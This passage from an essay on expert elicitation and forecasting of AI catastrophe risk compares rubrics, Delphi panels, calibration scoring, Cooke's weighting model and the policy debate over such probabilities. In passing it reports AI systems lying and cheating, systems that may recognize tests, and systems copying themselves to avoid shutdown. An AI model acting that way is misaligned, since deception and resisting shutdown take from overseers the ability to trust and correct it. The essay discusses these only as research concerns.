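Kahneman and his coauthors report no controlled test of the full protocol. Their main example is a venture capital firm whose members liked it and thought it had improved several investments, but the firm expected to need years to measure the effect. Srinivasan's undergraduate thesis, *Quantifying Effects of Automated Noise Auditing Notices and Decision Structuring* (2022), comes closer to testing it. In the experiment, 300 online participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and one group first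 answered questions that structured their thinking. The questions changed neither the consistency nor the accuracy of the predictions. The experiment could have missed a modest effect because the participants were split into four groups, and they had no expertise for the questions to organize. The result still gives some reason to doubt that rating parts first is enough to reduce disagreement.

An organizer could keep experts from adjusting their answers to fit an overall impression of the risk by giving each step of a causal chain to a different set of experts. But no expert would then answer every step, so the organizer couldn't see how one person's beliefs about different steps are related. Froolow lost the same information by mixing respondents at random.

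### Grant reviewers under a shared rubric

Like AI experts, grant reviewers judge the uncertain future of something complicated, and funders tell them which qualities to consider. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, using the agency's procedure. The reviewers did not agree at all on which applications were better. They also turned similar numbers of strengths and weaknesses into different scores. However, all 25 applications had eventually won funding, and reviewers find it harder to agree on a ranking when all the applications are good.

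In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) used a much broader collection of 134,991 reviews of funded and rejected applications to four Norwegian funders. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. For a single review, the correlation was between 0.18 and 0.29, so at least 71% of the variation came from something else, such as who the reviewer was. Averaging the three to five reviews an application typically received raised the correlation to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application.

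The same reviewers look close when measured by the distance between their scores and each application's mean, a distance that averaged only 0.57 points on a seven-point scale. But most applications scored around 5, so gaps of that size were enough to change how the applications ranked. The Delphi study's consensus rule has the same weakness, because it depends mainly on whether answers fall within one point of the median.

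Specialists' reviews showed about 15% more disagreement than those of general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted less. This could be because specialists notice problems on which informed people differ, or because funders send them the hardest applications. Reviewers responsible for assessing an application in depth showed about 6% less disagreement than others. If AI experts behave similarly, limiting a panel to people with the most relevant expertise won't necessarily narrow the range of its answers.

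The Norwegian researchers also conclude that generally harsh or generous reviewers cause little of the disagreement, because differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Their measure can't support this conclusion, because it records how far a reviewer is from colleagues but not in which direction. If half of all reviewers always scored one point too high and the other half one point too low, every reviewer would have about the same typical distance from the mean. Differences between reviewers would then explain almost none of the variation, even though harshness and generosity caused all of the disagreement. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether AI experts have a general level of worry that raises or lowers all their scores.

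In a randomized trial by Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, showing reviewers how their scores compared with their committee's did not bring overall scores closer together. The 42 reviewers rated 13 criteria before giving an overall score. Half received reports comparing their own scores with the committee's, and the other half received only general information. The result is based on 2,398 pairs of reviews.

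*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among reviewers of applications to a European Union research program, even before they discussed their scores. The applications were generally strong and scored highly, which may explain part of the agreement, since reviewers who rarely give low scores will rarely differ by much.

These studies had no group that judged applications without a rubric, so the rubrics may have prevented even worse disagreement. But they show that experts can share criteria, a scale and instructions and still agree very little. A probability such as 10% has a fixed meaning, which should give probabilities an advantage over grant scores such as "4 out of 7" and over severity ratings for AI risks.

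### Scoring software flaws

Software security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is closer to an AI risk rubric. An analyst rates eight features of a software flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and how much data it exposes. A fixed formula turns those ratings into a severity score from 0 to 10. Companies use the score to help decide which flaws to repair first.

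In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 196 CVSS users each rate four flaws. One feature, scope, records whether a flaw can affect resources beyond the security boundary of the component that contains it. For each of five flaws, about 60% of users said it couldn't and 40% said it could, which is only slightly more agreement than coin tosses would produce. Users also split 58% to 42% on whether one common website flaw requires any action by the victim. Part of the disagreement was over whether visiting the affected page counts as an action.

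The formula can exaggerate these disagreements or hide them. Suppose two analysts rate a flaw that lets an attacker run a malicious script in a visitor's browser. They agree on six features: the attack works over a network, is simple, needs no special access, does limited damage to confidentiality and integrity, and leaves the service running. Depending on the other two features, the CVSS formula gives these scores:

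| | Effects stay within the component | Effects spread beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Victim must act | 5.4 (medium) | 6.1 (medium) |
| Victim need not act | 6.5 (medium) | 7.2 (high) |

If one analyst's answers produce a score of 5.4 and the other's produce 7.2, the flaw gets two different severity labels. If the scores are 6.1 and 6.5, the analysts appear to agree closely, although they disagree on both features.

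Nine months later, Wunder and colleagues asked 59 of the users to rate the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings. Each person rated four flaws, so if a change to any one rating counted and changes were independent, about one rating in four would have changed. Some of the disagreement between people may therefore come from the same inconsistency that each person shows over time. Carlsmith's central estimate of AI risk also moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, so a tenfold gap between two experts on one day may not be a lasting disagreement. An organizer could check by asking experts again after a few months, without showing them their earlier answers.

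The official CVSS documents contain answers to many of the questions that divided the users, but 30% of the users had never read them. Users who consulted the documents or knew their rules gave the official answer more often, whereas years of experience made no measurable difference. Training might therefore reduce this kind of disagreement. Wunder and colleagues chose features and flaws that experienced users found difficult, so agreement on an ordinary flaw is probably higher. AI risk rubrics are newer and leave more questions open, as the experts' comments in the 2025 Delphi study showed, and many of those questions have no official answer.

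One user chose an answer for how an attacker gets in because it would produce the low total score that seemed right. An AI expert who already has a total in mind could score the steps of a causal chain the same way.

### Probability words

People can also appear to agree because they use the same words for different probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change officially defines its probability words, so "very likely" means more than 90% and "unlikely" means less than 33%. In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked volunteers what probabilities they thought such words conveyed in sentences from the panel's reports. The answers varied widely and tended to be closer to 50% than the official definitions, even when the volunteers had a table of those definitions. Answers were closer to the official definitions when the sentence gave the numerical range beside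 the word. Budescu and colleagues later found a similar benefit in samples from 24 countries.

The experiments tested readers, but the people who write such statements can misunderstand one another in the same way. Two AI experts could both sign a report calling extinction "unlikely" when one means 30% and the other 0.1%. If an organizer asked them for numbers, the measured disagreement would rise sharply although neither had changed their mind. The experiments' finding applies to AI better than most findings do, because it depends on how people understand ordinary words, not on what they know about the subject. It supports asking for numbers but gives no reason to think that splitting a risk into parts would help.

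### Risk matrices

A risk matrix can bring back the ambiguity that numbers remove. An organizer sorts risks into numbered bands for likelihood and severity on a grid, and often multiplies the two band numbers to get a score. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) describes the mathematical problems with this method. As with the broad bands in probabilistic risk assessment, very different estimates can share a band. If a scale from 0 to 1 is divided into five equal bands, 0.21 and 0.39 fall in the same band, while 0.39 and 0.41 fall in different ones.

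Multiplying the bands can put two risks in the wrong order:

| | Likelihood | Severity | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.39 | 0.39 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.152 |
| Risk B | 0.21 | 0.41 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.086 |

Risk B gets the higher score, but its expected loss is little more than half of Risk A's. Cox showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps under 10%. If the most severe risks tend to be the least likely, a matrix can rank risks worse than chance. Many AI risks probably follow that pattern, since fraud is common and extinction can happen at most once.

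With the same arithmetic, two experts who disagree about a risk can give it the same score. If one gives it 0.21 for both likelihood and severity and the other gives it 0.39 for both, each gets a score of 4, although the second expert's expected loss is more than three times the first's. An expert who gives it a likelihood of 0.05 and a severity of 0.75 also gets a 4. The median forecasts of AI extinction from the Forecasting Research Institute's two camps, 0.12% and 20%, would both fall in the lowest likelihood band if that band includes its upper limit.

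Bands that each cover a factor of ten would separate those two camps. Unlike the experiments, Cox's results are mathematical, so they apply to AI risks as much as to any other risks.

### Converging after seeing the group's answers

If everyone in a group moves halfway toward the average, the spread halves but the average doesn't change, so the group looks more certain without being more accurate. Jan Lorenz and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 2011, when they asked 144 students in Zurich about Swiss geography and crime statistics. The students answered each question five times, and on some questions they saw the others' answers or the group's average between rounds. Their answers then moved closer together without a comparable improvement in the group's accuracy, and the students became more confident.

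In a 2017 experiment, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola put people into online networks where each person saw the average answer of a few neighbors and no one was more central than anyone else. The groups' averages became more accurate as their answers converged, because people who started closer to the truth revised less. For example, suppose the true answer is 12 and two people say 10 and 50, for an average of 30. If both move halfway to 30, the average stays the same. If the first moves only to 12 and the second moves to 40, the average falls to 26. In networks with one central person, accuracy depended on whether that person's answer pulled the group toward the truth.

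Reviews of the Delphi method are also fairly positive. In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people working alone, two in which they were less accurate, and two in which they tied. Most Delphi experiments have used students and questions whose answers the researchers could check. Rowe and Wright also warned that a smaller spread of answers can come from pressure to conform as well as from real agreement.

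Grant reviewers on the same panel can largely agree with each other while different panels disagree about the same applications. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers. After panel discussions, it rose to 0.67 within panels, but it was −0.05 between panels. Each panel had come close to a consensus, but another panel would probably have reached a different one on the same applications.

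An AI Delphi study with one panel can't rule out that the experts converged because of accidents in their discussion. The organizer could randomly divide the experts into three or four panels and keep each panel's feedback separate. If the panels converged on similar answers, shared reasons or evidence would be a more plausible cause than such accidents, though the panels could still all share the same mistakes.

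There is less reason to expect Becker's improvement when the question is AI catastrophe, because the improvement depends on people with better answers being more reluctant to change them. Someone who knows roughly how many crimes Switzerland records would plausibly be reluctant, but nobody has had feedback on forecasts of human extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, both camps hardly changed their forecasts, so reluctance to change did not distinguish them.

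People can also revise their estimates by comparing their own answers to different questions. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) had 643 people estimate the prices of New York apartments and then review their estimates. Some reviewed them one at a time. Others reviewed pairs that a program had picked because the person had ranked the two apartments in the opposite order from most people. Reviewing these pairs made people's final estimates more accurate and more consistent with one another. Telling people that they disagreed with the majority made no significant difference.

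An organizer could ask AI experts to compare their own estimates for different dangers, such as AI and nuclear war, in the same way. But the program chose pairs using the majority's view, which pushes people toward the majority even if they don't know it. That works for apartments, where most people can tell which of two is worth more. For AI risks, the organizer could choose pairs at random or by subject, so that experts would check their own consistency without being pushed toward the majority.

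## Whether the scores are accurate

Experts can agree closely and still be wrong. Suppose five experts predict that an AI system will score 6%, 10%, 14%, 18% and 22% on a programming test, and it then scores 33%. Their average is 14%, so the panel's bias, its average minus the true value, is −19 points. The variance, the average squared distance of the answers from their own average, is 32. Together these give the average squared error of the five answers:

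mean squared error = bias² + variance = 361 + 32 = 393.

If the experts then read one another's reasons and each moves halfway toward the average, the variance falls to 8. The bias is still −19 points, so the mean squared error falls only to 369. A second panel that answered 13%, 23%, 33%, 43% and 53% would disagree far more, but its mean squared error would be 200 because it has no bias.

An organizer can remove the variance by publishing the panel's average, without getting the experts to agree. In the first example, the average has a squared error of 361 whether or not the experts converge. Scoring makes the average more accurate only if it reduces the bias, for instance by making experts consider a step that most of them had overlooked.

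### Calibration and the Brier score

A single probability is harder to check, because the event either happens or doesn't. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

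Well-calibrated forecasts can still be of little use if they don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 10 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09. Another forecaster gives 90% to ten events, nine of which happen, and about 1% to the other ninety, one of which happens. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a better Brier score of 0.019.

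Neither measure works for a single catastrophe. If none has happened by 2100, the skeptical camp's median forecast of 0.12% will have a better Brier score than the concerned camp's 20%. But that outcome is 99.88% likely by the skeptics' forecast and 80% likely by the concerned camp's, so it would favor the skeptics by a factor of only 1.25. Researchers therefore have to judge forecasters on other questions.

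### The tournament's forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. These 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to four AI results that came sooner than most participants expected.

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
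|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists gave each of the four results about two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65, which would be strong evidence for the specialists' view of AI progress. But the same advances in language models produced all four results, so the combined ratio is closer to that of a single result, between two and four, which is modest evidence.

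Specialists were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. Both groups also underestimated the cost of green hydrogen, specialists by more. Specialists expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

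Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. That success is little reason to use them to forecast catastrophes, because a rule that always predicts no extinction will be right whenever anyone is alive to check it.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. Their disagreement was useful because errors in different directions partly cancelled out.

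The organizers also hoped to learn whether the most accurate forecasters held a particular view of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so a good record on near-term questions is not yet a reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk. A real relationship could still exist, because a few dozen questions measure skill poorly. If luck caused four fifths of the variation in measured accuracy, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.13, which is too small to detect reliably among 169 people.

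### The expert panel's record

The institute's standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began forecasting in the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) divided the variation in the panel's forecasts into disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty, and found that each made up about half. A method that made the experts agree completely would still leave the half that comes from their own uncertainty.

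The panel has also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and reach 33% only by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A commenter pointed out that earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. The jump in ability was therefore probably smaller than the jump in scores, but the forecast was still about five years too slow.

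AI time horizons came close to the panel's year-end forecast within weeks. A time horizon is the length of the software tasks a system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. On April 20, 2026, the longest at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

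Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and reached a similar conclusion. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it, usually slightly. However, the comparison covers a single period of rapid progress, which would favor anyone who always predicts rapid progress.

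Events brought the experts and superforecasters closer together. Panelists forecast AI's importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture, and did so again nine months later. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap fell by about half. But individual forecasts moved in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

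Accurately recorded answers can still be reported in a misleading way. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" in 2030 as the best description of AI, but first reported the answers as probabilities of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out the mistake. An expert who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid progress" would answer 23%, and so would an expert who sees a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. Only the second expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of becoming the panel's verdict. The institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

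### What the record shows about catastrophe

These results mostly test forecasts of AI's capabilities, on which the concerned and skeptical camps largely agree. A superforecaster who now expects powerful AI in 2040 instead of 2060 has no reason to substantially raise their estimate of extinction risk by 2100 if it was low because they believed people would keep control. Much of the spread in estimates among Carlsmith's reviewers came from alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and no benchmark tests either directly.

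Timing still matters somewhat, because faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation. An expert who counted on that time should become more worried. The superforecasters gave the AI results low probabilities, which is also a reason to doubt that their success in geopolitics makes them reliable on AI. Neither point shows how much anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe should change.

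### Weighting experts by their record

If some experts forecast better than others, an organizer could give them more influence. The best-known method is the classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the two kinds of question that experts answer. The questions of interest have no known answer. The seed questions come from the same field, and the experts don't know the answers, but the organizer does or soon will.

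For each quantity, an expert usually gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The calibration score compares these expected shares, pᵢ, with the shares observed over N seed questions, sᵢ:

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

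calibration score = probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I.

An expert's calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. With ten seed questions, an expert whose four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values scores about 0.83. An overconfident expert whose intervals contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores about 0.002.

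An expert's information score is higher when their ranges are narrow compared with a background range that covers everyone's answers. Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, and experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff get no weight. If the overconfident expert above had twice the information score of the well-calibrated one, and both met the cutoff, the overconfident expert would still get less than half a percent of the weight.

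Many experts do poorly on seed questions. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. The differences in performance between experts are probably not just luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, repeatedly shuffled answers among the members of each panel and found that these differences were much larger in the real panels than in the shuffled ones.

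### Do performance weights work on new questions?

A weighted pool should perform well on the questions used to set its weights, so it needs to be tested on other questions. Researchers can rarely check the answers to the questions of interest, so they set the weights with some of the seed questions, whose answers are known, and test the pool on the rest. Colson and Cooke used about 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42.

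The weighted pools had a higher product of calibration and informativeness because their ranges were narrower. In the 49 studies, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but they were considerably more informative. Narrower ranges may be worth the lower calibration to someone designing a bridge, but a policymaker might prefer wider ranges for AI catastrophe, where the least likely outcomes matter most. The tests also cover only the middle 90% of each expert's distribution, so they provide almost no evidence about whether an expert's one-in-a-thousand chances are accurate.

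Early critics removed one seed question at a time and got weaker results for performance weights. Robert Clemen found that performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) found no significant advantage across 40 studies, although Lin and Cheng's earlier analysis of 28 had found one.

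Cooke replies, correctly, that removing one question biases the test. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, and a coin lands heads and tails equally often, so the two deserve equal weight. If an analyst removes one tails, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's. The pool then gives tails only a 32% chance, and the analyst tests the pool on the tails that was removed. Removing a fifth of the questions causes a milder form of the same bias, so this bias probably doesn't inflate the later results for performance weights. However, Cooke helped write both of the favorable analyses, and both use the method's own scores to decide which pool is better.

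A different comparison suggests that asking experts for a range matters more than how their answers are weighted. Organizers often just average the experts' best guesses. Cooke and colleagues found that combining the experts' full distributions and taking the median gave a typical error about 32% lower than that average with equal weights, and about 39% lower with performance weights. (The average's error was 1.46 and 1.65 times as large, which they call improvements of 46% and 65%.) The figure for performance weights may also be too favorable, because it appears to use the same questions that set the weights.

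In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200. SaferAI's method shares this advantage because it also combines its experts' distributions instead of averaging their medians, even though it gives each expert equal weight.

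Performance weights can also hide disagreement completely. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analyzed, the weighted answer was identical to a single expert's. If that expert is much better than the others, the result may well be more accurate, but the published distribution doesn't show what anyone else thought.

### Agreeing through discussion

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which uses discussion instead of a test. Each expert first privately writes down a range and a few other values for a quantity. A facilitator shows these to the group, and the experts explain their differences. They then agree on one distribution that should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, even if it differs from their own views.

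SHELF can use reasons that a scoring formula ignores. If one expert knows that an old data set has an error, the others can hear this and adjust, whereas Cooke's method would give that expert more weight only if the knowledge also helped on the seed questions. But SHELF has no built-in check on whether the persuasive experts are the accurate ones. Its result is also a single distribution by design, so readers can see the original disagreement only if the organizer publishes the individual judgments too. (SaferAI's IDEA protocol also includes discussion but collects a separate final answer from each expert.)

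An impartial observer who had spent eight weeks hearing the concerned and skeptical camps argue about existential catastrophe might still not know which was right. The group would then have to agree on a very wide distribution or compromise on a question that the debate hadn't resolved.

### Seed questions for AI risk

The classical model is already demanding to run, as Hanea and Nane acknowledge in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. For AI risk, the organizer would also have to find seed questions that resemble the question of interest. Some could be found for the early steps in Carlsmith's chain, but they would be less relevant to the later steps.

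| Step | Possible seed question | What it would leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | METR's longest time horizon at the end of next year | Whether such abilities add up to an APS system |
| Incentives | Share of large firms that let AI agents spend money without approval | Whether firms would deploy systems they knew to be dangerous |
| Alignment difficulty | How much a new training method reduces deception in a standard test | Whether it works on systems that can recognize tests |
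| High-impact failures | Insured losses from AI incidents next year | Whether losses could grow to $1 trillion |
| Disempowerment | Nothing close | Almost everything |
| Catastrophe | None, since it is largely a question of ethics | Everything |

The choice of seed questions could determine which experts get the most weight. Experts who expected fast progress would have scored well on questions about capabilities since 2022. Those who expected society to cope might have scored well on questions about whether each new system would cause a disaster. An organizer who used only one kind of question could end up giving nearly all the weight to one camp, and using a formula would make that choice look neutral.

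Skill on short-range questions may also not carry over to long-range ones. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports a 2015 finding by Barbara Mellers and colleagues that superforecasters were as good at distinguishing what would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days. That is a large advantage, but a forecast for 2100 covers more than 70 years.

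Estimating a causal chain also requires skill at conditional forecasting, because each step after the first is estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions. However, earlier AI forecasters did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions. People may not have the same weakness, but the result shows that skill at ordinary questions doesn't guarantee skill at conditional ones. An organizer could therefore include conditional seeds, such as how a company's incident rate will change if it adopts a particular safeguard, and score only those whose condition comes true.

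### The case against using these probabilities in policy

If nobody can show which estimates of existential risk are accurate, perhaps governments should not rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) defend this conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, though they do not object to such forecasts as an academic activity. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting the release of open AI models, must be able to justify the restriction to the people it burdens, and that a number with no explanation is not a justification. They then argue that none of the usual ways to justify a probability works for existential risk from AI.

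An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Human extinction from AI has no good reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a matter of degree, since every event is unique in some way, but they think that extinct animals and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The debate between the two camps partly supports this view, since the camps started from different reference classes and their final estimates were more than a hundredfold apart.

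Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size to damage. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no comparable theory exists.

Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates that rest on personal judgment, without past cases or theory, feelings dressed up as numbers. They point to the spread in the tournament, where the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Spread alone doesn't prove that every estimate is worthless, because one group could have good reasons and the other bad ones. But a policymaker who can't tell which group has the good reasons has much the same problem as if every estimate were worthless.

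Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on other questions is little reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of tiny risks, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating such risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that the second gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, showing reliably that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and around a trillion with the Brier score.

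Those enormous numbers depend on the design of the test. When two forecasters answer different questions, luck in the outcomes outweighs the small difference between them. If both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels. If those questions are also all about events with true chances below 1%, roughly a thousand are enough under either score. An organizer could plausibly collect that many from insurance, engineering and public health. Such a test could therefore detect exaggeration of small risks in principle, though a forecaster who passed it might still exaggerate the risk from AI.

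Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and some communities may treat a high estimate as a sign of commitment. These suspicions are reasonable, especially since most AI surveys use self-selected panels. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, less convincingly, that scoring rules give a forecaster who is unsure between several probabilities an incentive to report one near the top of the range. But if a forecaster thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right, the correct probability to use in a decision is the average, about 0.5%.

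Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use these estimates to justify restricting AI development. They prefer policies that help whether the risk is high or negligible. They accept forecasts of milestones such as AI's effect on jobs, where forecasters can build a relevant track record.

### Replies

In a comment published with the essay on AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase that risk. A policy meant to do well across the whole range of estimates also has to do well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is a defensible view about liberty but doesn't follow from the unreliability of the estimates.

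Another commenter objected to both sides that a policymaker needs to know how much a particular policy would change the risk, which a single overall probability doesn't show. For an asteroid, forecasters can assume that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no equally clear baseline, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. The experts in the 2025 Delphi study had a similar problem when they had to imagine "business as usual".

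Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities can help policymakers even when an event is rare or unprecedented. The paper presents forecasts as a complement to scenarios and qualitative predictions, and as a way to find out who is consistently right about AI progress. A government that leaves AI unregulated is also acting on some view of the risk, even if it refuses to give a number. The tournament results count against part of this argument, however, because forecasters who were more accurate about AI progress have not so far tended toward any particular view of extinction risk.

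Ajeya Cotra is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor, but has some sympathy with them. *Science and speculation* (Cotra 2026) compares science to a court, which excludes rumors even when they are real evidence. Such rules slow science down. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. But Cotra expects that governments that acted more freely on speculation would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI carefully.

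Cotra disagrees about whether there is time to wait. AI changes so quickly that studies go out of date before researchers can repeat them. In a randomized trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down. When METR tried to study later tools, participants dropped out or changed their tasks because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI. Cotra still thinks researchers have a chance of reaching a consensus strong enough to support technical standards, because they now have systems to experiment on, and those systems have already lied and cheated in thousands of public cases. A commenter asked how large that chance was.

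On this view, policy should rest on shared evidence about AI systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of that. The remaining dispute is over what to do if the evidence arrives too late. A government may then have only a speculative estimate, and the slow standards of evidence that usually prevent bad policy could also block a policy that is needed.

### Does splitting the probability help?

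One of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints is that forecasters give numbers without explaining them. They praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasons and say policymakers should ignore surveys that report only totals. Scoring each factor separately, with a reason for each score, addresses this complaint and lets the public see which claim a policy depends on.

Scoring risk factors separately does not supply the missing evidence. Forecasters have past data for some factors, such as the number of ransomware groups or the next year's benchmark scores, but not for whether AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. And a product is as uncertain as its most uncertain factor. Suppose good evidence settled five of Carlsmith's premises, and their product was 0.2, but estimates for alignment difficulty still ran from 0.1% to 95%, as his reviewers' did. The overall probability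 would run from 0.02% to 19%, a 950-fold range.

Splitting a route to catastrophe into steps can put a firm upper limit on its probability, because a chain of steps can't be more likely than its least likely step. Strong evidence that one step has at most a 1% chance would limit the whole chain to 1%, however speculative the other steps were. Showing that the chain has at least a 1% chance requires a defensible minimum for every step. This makes a low estimate easier to justify than a high one, although only for that route to catastrophe. If the chain instead lists what must go right for humanity to survive, a high estimate of the risk is easier to justify, because it only takes strong evidence that one step is unlikely.

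Governments can also act on individual factors without accepting any total. Evidence that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown, for example, would justify security requirements for the companies that run them, even if nobody knew how likely those systems were to cause an existential catastrophe.
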